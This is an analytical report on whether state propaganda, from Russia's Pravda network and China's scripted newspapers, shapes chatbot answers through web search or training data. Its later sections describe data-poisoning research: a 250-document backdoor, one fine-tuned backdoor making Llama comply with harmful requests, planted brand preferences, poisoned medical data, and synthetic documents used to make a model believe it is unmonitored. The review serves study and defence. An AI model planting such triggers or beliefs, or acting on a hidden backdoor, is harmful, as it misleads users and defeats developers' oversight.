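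The two teams also coded answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", while the later study counted only answers that confirmed the claim. This difference has a limited effect on the results for answers that cited Pravda. An appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, classifies the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting the claim. Ten described conflicting reports, and ten called the claim unverified. If NewsGuard's analysts had counted all twenty as misinformation, the study's rate would have doubled, but only to 10%. The appendix gives no such breakdown for cautious answers that did not cite Pravda.

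*LLMs grooming or data voids?* also accuses NewsGuard of mixing up claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules don't support that, because they count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation. The complaint about transparency is fairer. NewsGuard described in detail only five of its 15 claims, the five that the later team reused. It withheld the full set of prompts and the results for each chatbot, so nobody can rerun the same test or check whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok did better than the other six.

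Timing may also have played a part. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four repeated the story as fact. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, so NewsGuard asked within about two weeks of the story's appearance. On 22 April, Grok still cited Pravda in six of its eight answers to the same question, but the other three chatbots did not cite it. In November Alena Radina, a media researcher writing for UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, asked ChatGPT and Copilot about the effigy and Truth Social stories. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina presents this as an anecdote, and the chatbots had changed in the meantime, but the sequence fits a breaking-news void that fact-checkers gradually filled, helped by NewsGuard's own report.

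NewsGuard's earlier work gives another reason not to read its 34% as a measure of the Pravda network's effect. In July 2024 the company tested ten chatbots on claims from Storm-1516, the Russian operation whose stories ran on John Mark Dougan's fake local newspapers, and found that 32% of answers repeated them. The two rates are nearly the same, even though Pravda publishes millions of articles a year and Dougan had 167 sites. The operations share some stories, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the rate depends more on how NewsGuard words and scores its tests than on how much text an operation publishes.

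### Audits since 2025

By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda. In that month's audit, NewsGuard found that they still repeated Russian false claims and cited other unreliable Russian sources for them, according to Sadeghi. Sadeghi concludes that the problem is the saturation of the web with a story, not any one source. The finding also means that the Pravda network's copies of a story were not necessary for a chatbot to repeat it, at least once the story had spread elsewhere.

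CivilNet's test, published in September 2026, is the most recent. The team chose seven narratives from disinformation campaigns that ran before Armenia's parliamentary election that June. It tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on them in Armenian, Russian and English, running each prompt twice, and collected 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers, and the fact-checkers reviewed the scores. Gemini had the highest rate of propaganda, 36%. Grok had 19.8% and never refused a request. ChatGPT had 15.6% and Claude 14.6%, but Claude accounted for 18 of the 25 refusals.

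Almost all the errors on neutral questions concerned one narrative. Earlier in the year, faked videos had shown the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth verbally attacking Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. When Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked whether internationally renowned artists had criticized him, the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. Only one of their 144 answers to neutral questions about the other six narratives was wrong.

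A data void would produce that contrast. Questions about rigged elections or military aid lead to plenty of reporting, while few journalists write articles establishing that no celebrity has criticized a prime minister. The link to the disinformation campaign is weaker, because in the examples CivilNet gives, the chatbots didn't name the musicians from the faked videos. Claude named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet found no such criticism from any of them and describes Gemini's additions as embellishment of a claim already in circulation. The chatbots may equally have guessed, since it is plausible that some famous Armenian has criticized the government. The question is also harder to mark than most, because a single genuine remark by any well-known artist would make "yes" correct.

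A real campaign targeted Armenia, whatever its effect on chatbots. Leaked documents describe Russian plans to influence models there, and Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) counted 18 false claims about the Armenian government between April and November 2025, with 45 million views on social media and elsewhere. False claims viewed that often can also reach models through ordinary people who repeat them.

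### Whether a data void rules out flooding

The Manchester and Bern researchers reason that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions, but all 34 citations came from answers to five narrow questions. Their best evidence comes from two questions that differ by one word. None of the 32 answers about whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine cited Pravda. When the question named Armenia instead of Ukraine, Copilot cited the network in all eight of its answers. The story had received much less attention in Armenia.

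So the average rate can be low even when one chatbot's rate on one question is very high. Copilot also cited Pravda every time it answered two other questions, one about NATO facilities in Odesa and one about a Ukrainian official who had supposedly stolen $46 million. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, and Grok produced the other six. Because repeated answers varied little, the study's 416 answers are closer to 52 observations, one for each pairing of a question and a chatbot. All 34 citations came from five of those pairs.

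The researchers inferred the data voids from how specific the questions were, rather than measuring them directly, but five of the ten narrow questions produced no Pravda citations. One of those was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy, which is as narrow as the question about Odesa. Counting the reliable pages available for each question would have been a better test.

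Flooding may have played a part even if data voids explain every citation. A void explains why a Pravda page faced little competition, but the page was available to cite because the network had published it. The researchers argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda translates Russian material whether or not Western media cover it. This is a reasonable argument about intent but weak evidence about effect. An operator who republishes everything doesn't need to identify the gaps in advance, because some of the articles will fill them anyway.

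Propagandists can also create data voids, as they did with "crisis actors" and perhaps with Jepp Hansen. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges this possibility, and two of the publications that warn about grooming describe it as exploiting voids. Sadeghi writes of bad actors who strategically fill data voids, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a chatbot study for ISD, describes targeting voids as the way states may attempt LLM grooming. By that definition, the Armenian laboratory answers would be a small success for grooming.

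Both sides expect trouble mainly on subjects that have had little coverage. Sadeghi reports that nearly all the chatbots NewsGuard tested correctly described the massacre at Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, as a Russian atrocity. The exception was the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which repeated its government's position. The two sides disagree about how often users ask about poorly covered subjects, and neither has data on that. The Manchester and Bern researchers think such trouble is rare, because a user has to ask a very specific question about one of these subjects and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. They ask AI companies to publish aggregate figures on how people use chatbots.

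Differences between languages complicate the idea of a data void. In January 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in other languages it tested. These are among the most widely used languages in the world, so a shortage of text can't be the problem. Sadeghi attributes it to weak fact-checking and a large supply of state-affiliated news. In the formula above, *r* can be small relative to *m* even when both are large, and then the volume of propaganda matters a good deal.

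Most of the false answers in the Manchester and Bern study fit neither explanation neatly. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Gemini's false answers might reflect something the model had learned in training, a page from another site, or a tendency to agree with the question. The researchers think it unlikely that the chatbots invented their answers, because they saw no made-up web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes. But a shared tendency to agree with the question would also explain why the chatbots made the same mistakes.

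### Tests that could separate the explanations

Auditors can switch search off to see whether a false answer depends on retrieval, but if the answer stays false, the chatbot could be guessing rather than repeating a claim it learned in training. To tell the difference, auditors need control questions about false claims that nobody has published, in the same form as the questions about published ones. For example, an auditor could ask about secret laboratories in a country that no such rumour has mentioned. A chatbot that affirms the unpublished claims as often as the published ones is guessing.

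A comparison of models trained before and after a flood would address the training route more directly. Newer models differ in many other ways, so the control claims are needed here too. If *P* is the rate at which a model affirms the flooded claims with search off, and *C* the rate for the controls, the estimated effect is

(*P*after − *P*before) − (*C*after − *C*before)

An improvement that makes a model more likely to reject false claims of all kinds lowers *P* and *C* together and largely cancels out. The method works only if the controls are as believable as the flooded claims and the older model's training data ended before the flood began. The Pravda network was already spreading false claims in 2022, so few models still in service are old enough, but researchers can download older open models.

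Testing base models would help because post-training can teach a model to reject a claim it absorbed earlier. DFRLab tested only whether Llama could continue known articles. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities that a base model assigns to a false statement and its true counterpart, then repeat the comparison after post-training. If the base model favored the false statement but the finished assistant did not, that would mean the flooding had influenced the model but not the answers users receive.

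To test whether the flood causes errors in answers based on web searches, a researcher can run an open model on a private index, delete the network's pages and ask the question again. If the model then answers correctly or responds that it has no information, the flood caused the error. If it repeats the same story from RT, the flood made no difference to that answer. Adding reliable pages one at a time would show how many it takes to correct the answer, and whether that number rises with the number of planted copies. If one reliable page is enough however many copies there are, the remedy is to write the missing page, as Golebiewski and boyd proposed for search engines in 2018.

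## Coordinated state newspapers in Chinese training data

No test has yet shown that the Pravda network changed what a model learned in training. The best evidence that coordinated text can change what a model learns comes from China, where the authorities direct newspapers across the country to print the same articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text into a training corpus and measured how training on it changes a model's answers. Only one of the paper's six studies is an experiment on training.

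### How one article reaches many newspapers

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party, or another central body, writes an article and directs newspapers to run it. Editors adapt it lightly, and readers cannot easily tell that the government wrote it. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this scripted propaganda in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. They found it in the vast majority of party newspapers on 90% of days between 2012 and 2022.

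*Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that scripted articles rose from 7% of front-page newspaper articles in 2012 to 20% in 2021, and that newspapers increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word. About a tenth of the articles on the home page of Sina, a popular news portal, were also scripted. Most scripts concern politics and nationalism, but a fifth cover crime and crises.

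To study the effect on language models, Waight, Yang and colleagues gathered 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" through officially approved material. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

### Tracing the text in a web corpus

The researchers searched CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, which holds about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. If **a** and **b** list how often each sequence occurs in two documents, the similarity is

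cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they use the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

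About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that documents sharing text with state media are 41 times as common in Chinese training data as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts state media text found anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

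Most matched documents share only some passages with a state article, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches included a machinery manufacturer's site and one for reading novels. The researchers think that some of the text comes from newspapers that had to carry the scripts, but that more of it is official wording that other writers have picked up. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's language has spread rather than the number of planted articles.

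This spread makes the text hard to remove. A developer can exclude the Pravda network by blocking a few domains, but blocking China's government and news sites would leave most of the matched documents in place. Deduplication of CulturaX had not removed these partial copies either.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about as many typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

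Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases.

Many of the state phrases are slogans. One includes Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", and a model could have learned it from almost any official page. To test whether the training data contained whole articles, the researchers also randomly selected three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that they were trained on the articles themselves.

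### The training experiment

For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each from a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

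They saved each version at ten points, up to 64,000 training examples, and gave each saved copy the same post-training, mostly in English. Then they asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

After 6,400 examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Those examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so, and the general web pages had the smallest effect.

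Such a rate measures how often answers shifted but not how far, and some shifts were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The version trained on other state-controlled news denied that China is autocratic but described its system as a hybrid.

This is the paper's causal evidence. The three versions started from the same model and differed only in the documents added, so the documents caused the differences between their answers. It is less certain which feature of the scripted articles mattered, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics". The scripted articles may have covered more flattering subjects as well as using more flattering language.

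The size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to counter the new documents, and the model was trained on them last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. Post-training in Chinese instead of English made the effect smaller, in line with Graf and colleagues' finding that clean post-training weakens a planted preference. However, the overall pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

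The training shifted answers most in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. Answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, shifted the next most, and answers in English shifted less. If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers about the Chinese government should also be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

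### The same question in Chinese and English

In a preregistered test, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after translation into a single language, without knowing which had been written in Chinese. They chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

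The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so each company's larger model showed the wider gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

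The gap also appeared with 952 questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Judging by the researchers' sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, only about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations there opened with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slant could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

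### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because one government then has an unusually large influence on what people write in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

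In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or more critical.

This result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from freer ones in wealth, form of government and how much text they have online, and any of these could affect a model's answers.

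### Other explanations for the gap

The models' answers about Denmark and Norway were no more favorable in the local language, which is evidence against the explanation that people think better of their own government than foreigners do and write accordingly. When the researchers asked about the United States and China instead of the speakers' own country, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China.

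Sincere opinion is harder to separate from censorship. If critics delete their posts or never write them, the remaining text is favourable even if officials wrote none of it. The cross-country study can't distinguish this effect from that of coordinated articles. The training experiment separates them only partly, because the general Chinese web pages, which come from a censored web, also made Llama more favourable to the government.

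Post-training could widen the gap if a developer does most of it in English, because its models may learn to give balanced answers in English while their answers in Turkmen stay close to what they absorbed in pretraining. Comparing against Spanish instead of English gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on something peculiar to English answers, but post-training could still be weaker in small languages. Weaker post-training would not explain where the favourable answers came from, and pretraining text is the obvious source. The paper also doesn't rule out that models learn to infer a user's views from the language of the question and give answers the user is likely to welcome.

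Translation is a less likely cause. The judges saw each pair of answers in both languages, and the results held whichever language they read. A question may still sound harsher in one language than the other, since words such as "autocrat" have no exact equivalents. But that should have affected questions about every country, and the strong tilt appeared only for some.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. This is reasonable for China, where they can trace the text from newspaper to training corpus and show experimentally that it influences a model. For the other 37 countries, they have evidence only for the last of these steps.

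### Newer models

The original tests used models that were already old when the paper appeared, so Messing (2026), one of its authors, repeated several of them on current models. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free (the correlation between press freedom and this tilt was −0.89). Every current model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

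Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the memorised phrases. Part of that rise may come from his test, because he instructed only the new models to continue the text directly, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion site. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones avoids this problem and still shows that models complete the state phrases at least as often.

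DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. It used phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. The Chinese government can regulate DeepSeek directly, so this result is weak evidence of how state text on the open web affects models made elsewhere.

### Why small languages are more exposed

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents WORLDSTATEMEDIA, a dataset of articles from state media websites found in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training corpora. It contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing repeat captures of the same web address. Its broad definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

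State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen, 7.8% of the Belarusian, 1.0% of the Russian and only 0.2% of the Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while the CulturaX count included state wording on other sites, where most of it appeared.

The Uyghur figure does not measure the share of Chinese propaganda. The researchers class 58.5% of those state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages, as coming from government-controlled outlets. The remaining state media pages have no label. Some of the controlled outlets may not be Chinese, because the dataset puts the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, in the same category.

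The share is high mainly because there is so little Uyghur text. FineWeb-2 has about 166,000 pages in the language, so some 30,000 pages are enough to reach 17.8%. The same number would make up 0.005% of the corpus's 636 million Chinese pages. Governments also pay for news in languages with too few readers to support many commercial publishers, and they usually give it away. This news is not necessarily propaganda. State outlets supply 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, and all of these outlets are broadcasters that the dataset classes as independent.

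Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats its wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. But a model asked a question in Uyghur can also draw on what it learned in other languages, which may weaken this influence. Nobody has measured by how much, because the 37-country study did not include Uyghur.

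Li and colleagues tested the retrieval route by asking four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. In one condition, the system retrieved only from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, much as it might in a language that one government dominates. Answers then depended more on the language of the question. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. With those articles, two of the models agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory as when asked in the languages of its rivals. Articles in the countries' own languages, which are closer to the situation of a Uyghur speaker, had a smaller effect.

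### By-product or purpose

China's scripted articles meet most of the definition of flooding, since one actor directs the publication of a very large number of documents, but the intent to shape what models learn is missing. The government was scripting newspapers for human readers a decade before ChatGPT, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been unintentional. This is better called incidental influence, which leaves the word "flooding" for text that someone publishes to shape what models learn.

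The difference matters to anyone defending a model. An official writing for newspaper readers has no reason to change the wording when a developer adds a filter, but someone writing for models would try to get around it.

Waight and colleagues worry that governments will now begin to deliberately shape what language models learn, which they have so far done by accident. Chatbots can be persuasive, and they repeat a government's message without naming the source. Authoritarian governments are well placed to do this because they can make many outlets repeat one message and can afford to keep it free, while independent publishers put up paywalls and sue AI companies.

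Li and colleagues' data offer some support for the last point. Among English-language pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute a sharp rise from late 2024 to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. But state media shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. These figures imply that government-controlled outlets' share of English pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

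The incentive may also be weaker than it looks. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, writes that authoritarian governments are already benefiting from their investment in state media, but none of the six studies measured whether a chatbot's answer changed anyone's mind. The effect is also strongest in the government's own language, whose readers it can already reach through newspapers and television. A government has more to gain from reaching emigrants, people in neighbouring countries and speakers of minority languages.

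A rise in volume alone would be weak evidence that a government had started writing for models, because scripting in Chinese newspapers was already increasing every few years before chatbots became popular. Stronger evidence would be state text that crawlers can easily collect but hardly anyone reads, as on the Pravda sites.

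## Experiments on how many planted documents change a model

In Waight and colleagues' training experiment, a few million tokens of state news shifted a model's answers, but that text was added at the end of pretraining and there was little other Chinese text to dilute it. The rest of the corpus would dilute a flood of web pages more. Several teams have imitated this dilution by planting a known amount of text in a corpus and training models on it from scratch.

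The most quoted result from these experiments is that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model, however large it is. Propagandists and advertisers want to plant beliefs instead, and the evidence on that is thinner and more mixed.

### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents.

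Each planted document opened with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability of an average token, so gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training.

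The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

Two experiments that used less compute showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The planted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. In the other, the researchers used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

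### Why the count matters more than the share

A simplified calculation shows why extra clean text does so little to stop a backdoor. Suppose that *m* planted documents follow a phrase with one continuation and *r* other documents follow it with a different one. If the model gives the planted continuation probability *q*, its loss on these documents is

−*m* log *q* − *r* log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* = *m*/(*m* + *r*). No ordinary web page contains the trigger, so *r* is zero and the best value of *q* is 1, whether the corpus holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. There only have to be enough planted documents for training to move the parameters that far.

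Dilution can still have some effect, because ordinary text keeps adjusting the same parameters. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. But when the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were trained with different amounts of clean text, a fourfold difference hardly changed the result at either size, which is fairly direct evidence that dilution matters little.

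A contested belief is different because other documents contradict it. If a developer doubles the corpus by adding more of the same kind of web text, *r* doubles, and a propagandist has to double *m* to keep the same *q*. The same ratio applied to search results in a data void. It suggests that the success of a contested claim depends on the planted share of the text on that subject. By this reasoning, 250 pages might establish a fact about a village that nobody else has written about, but they would have little effect against years of reporting on the war in Ukraine.

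The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles will change a chatbot's opinion, although DFRLab cited it when warning about the Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

### Planted preferences

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested beliefs as well as backdoors. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and replaced 0.1% of the text with planted material. To change beliefs, they wrote made-up conversations in which an assistant always preferred one of two products or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They used 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as one in which the assistant said Mont Blanc was taller than Mount Everest.

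The researchers then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data. On questions held back from training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers for both products and facts. One model with 7 billion parameters told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

A planted share of 0.1% is large. It came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 backdoor documents contained. Zhang and colleagues also report that the effect of a gibberish backdoor survived post-training at 0.001%, but they didn't test beliefs at that rate.

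In the experiment whose main result appeared at the start of this report, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with a separate set of models for each pair. The team wrote 60 short questions and answers per pair, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept the other 20 for testing. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped.

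In the largest model, planted text making up 0.01% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.2%, a gain of 18.7 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, the gain over an unpoisoned model was 3.3 points.

Multiplying each rate by the size of the training text gives the amount of planted text behind each result:

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Gain before post-training | Gain after |
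|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
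| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before post-training, the gain follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. About 0.27 million planted tokens had a similar effect on the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models, although they made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's data. This looks closer to the backdoor result than one would expect from the argument about rival evidence.

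The likely reason is that the models had no strong preference to overturn. Unpoisoned models were close to 50%, and ordinary web pages may seldom compare Citroën with Renault on rough roads. Larger models may also need fewer examples, but model size and corpus size rose together in this experiment, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

If the share of planted text matters, reaching 0.01% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix would take about 420,000 web pages of average length. If the count matters, it would take only about 3,700 pages to hold 5.2 million tokens, which made up the same share of the training data for Graf and colleagues' largest model. An advertiser could easily publish that many, even allowing for pages that never reach the corpus.

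The gain levelled off at around 20 points. Ten times as much planted text made almost no difference to the largest model, which still chose the other brand in more than a quarter of comparisons. The backdoor, by contrast, took full effect with 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues planted the same 40 short texts repeatedly, which may teach a model those texts better than it teaches a general preference.

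### What post-training removes

Post-training removed most of the effect, which is the most reassuring result for developers but also the least certain. Each score is based on 20 test items for each of three brand pairs, so a gain of two or three points could be partly noise. In the largest model, the highest planting rate left a smaller gain after post-training than the middle rate did.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures above are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The researchers also tested the text without speaker labels, which made it look more like ordinary web prose. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model then gained 18.2 points before post-training, but ended 0.3 points below the unpoisoned model afterwards. This result may be more relevant to flooding, which usually consists of articles, although the unlabelled texts were still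 questions followed by answers.

Graf and colleagues used small models and tried only one recipe for post-training. They compared the probabilities of prepared sentences instead of collecting free answers, so their scores don't measure how often a user would notice the bias. In Zhang and colleagues' models, planted beliefs remained measurable after two stages of post-training. The two studies used different planted text and post-training data, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

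Other evidence suggests that larger models are easier to influence. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful or biased. One set contained hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter, to simulate a company accidentally collecting one-sided news. Larger models generally picked up the planted behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

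This is compatible with the finding that larger models lost more of the brand preference. Bowen and colleagues planted their examples in the last stage of training, while Graf and colleagues planted theirs early and finished with clean examples. If larger models learn faster, they will pick up a late bias quickly and also respond more strongly to clean post-training. The timing of planted text could then matter as much as its amount, and someone who publishes on the open web has little control over when a model will train on it.

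### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues implanted false and potentially harmful medical statements in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), the US healthcare research agency's summary of their Nature Medicine article. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

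Because the benchmark scores did not change, a developer who relied on them would see no sign that anything was wrong. Alber and colleagues therefore built a separate check, which compares a model's answers with a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. The check works in medicine because experts have already compiled such databases, but few political subjects have one.

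The increase is modest, and 0.001% of a large corpus is still a lot of text. In the Olmo 3 mix, it would be about 59 million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the 250 backdoor documents contained. Accurate medical text is plentiful on the web, so the result suggests that competing accurate text doesn't fully protect a model. But a model's training data can include plenty of accurate text about common treatments and little about a rare one, and an average over many questions doesn't separate the two.

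### Beliefs planted with varied documents

Other researchers study how firmly a model holds a planted belief. They mostly want to test AI systems safely, for example by making a model believe that nobody is monitoring it. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a detailed account of an imaginary world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news reports, textbook chapters and academic papers. Finally, the researchers train a finished assistant on these documents in the same way as in pretraining.

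Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the synthetic documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

The planted claims affected much more than answers to direct questions. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and could carry the error into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the beliefs survived an instruction to reason from first principles and a four-turn argument with another model. Giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't help either.

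The same claims had a much weaker effect when the researchers only put them in the prompt. The models used them in their answers but often abandoned them when challenged. A chatbot may therefore be easier to argue out of a false claim it has just found on the web than one it learned in training, although a prompt written to persuade is not the same as a search result.

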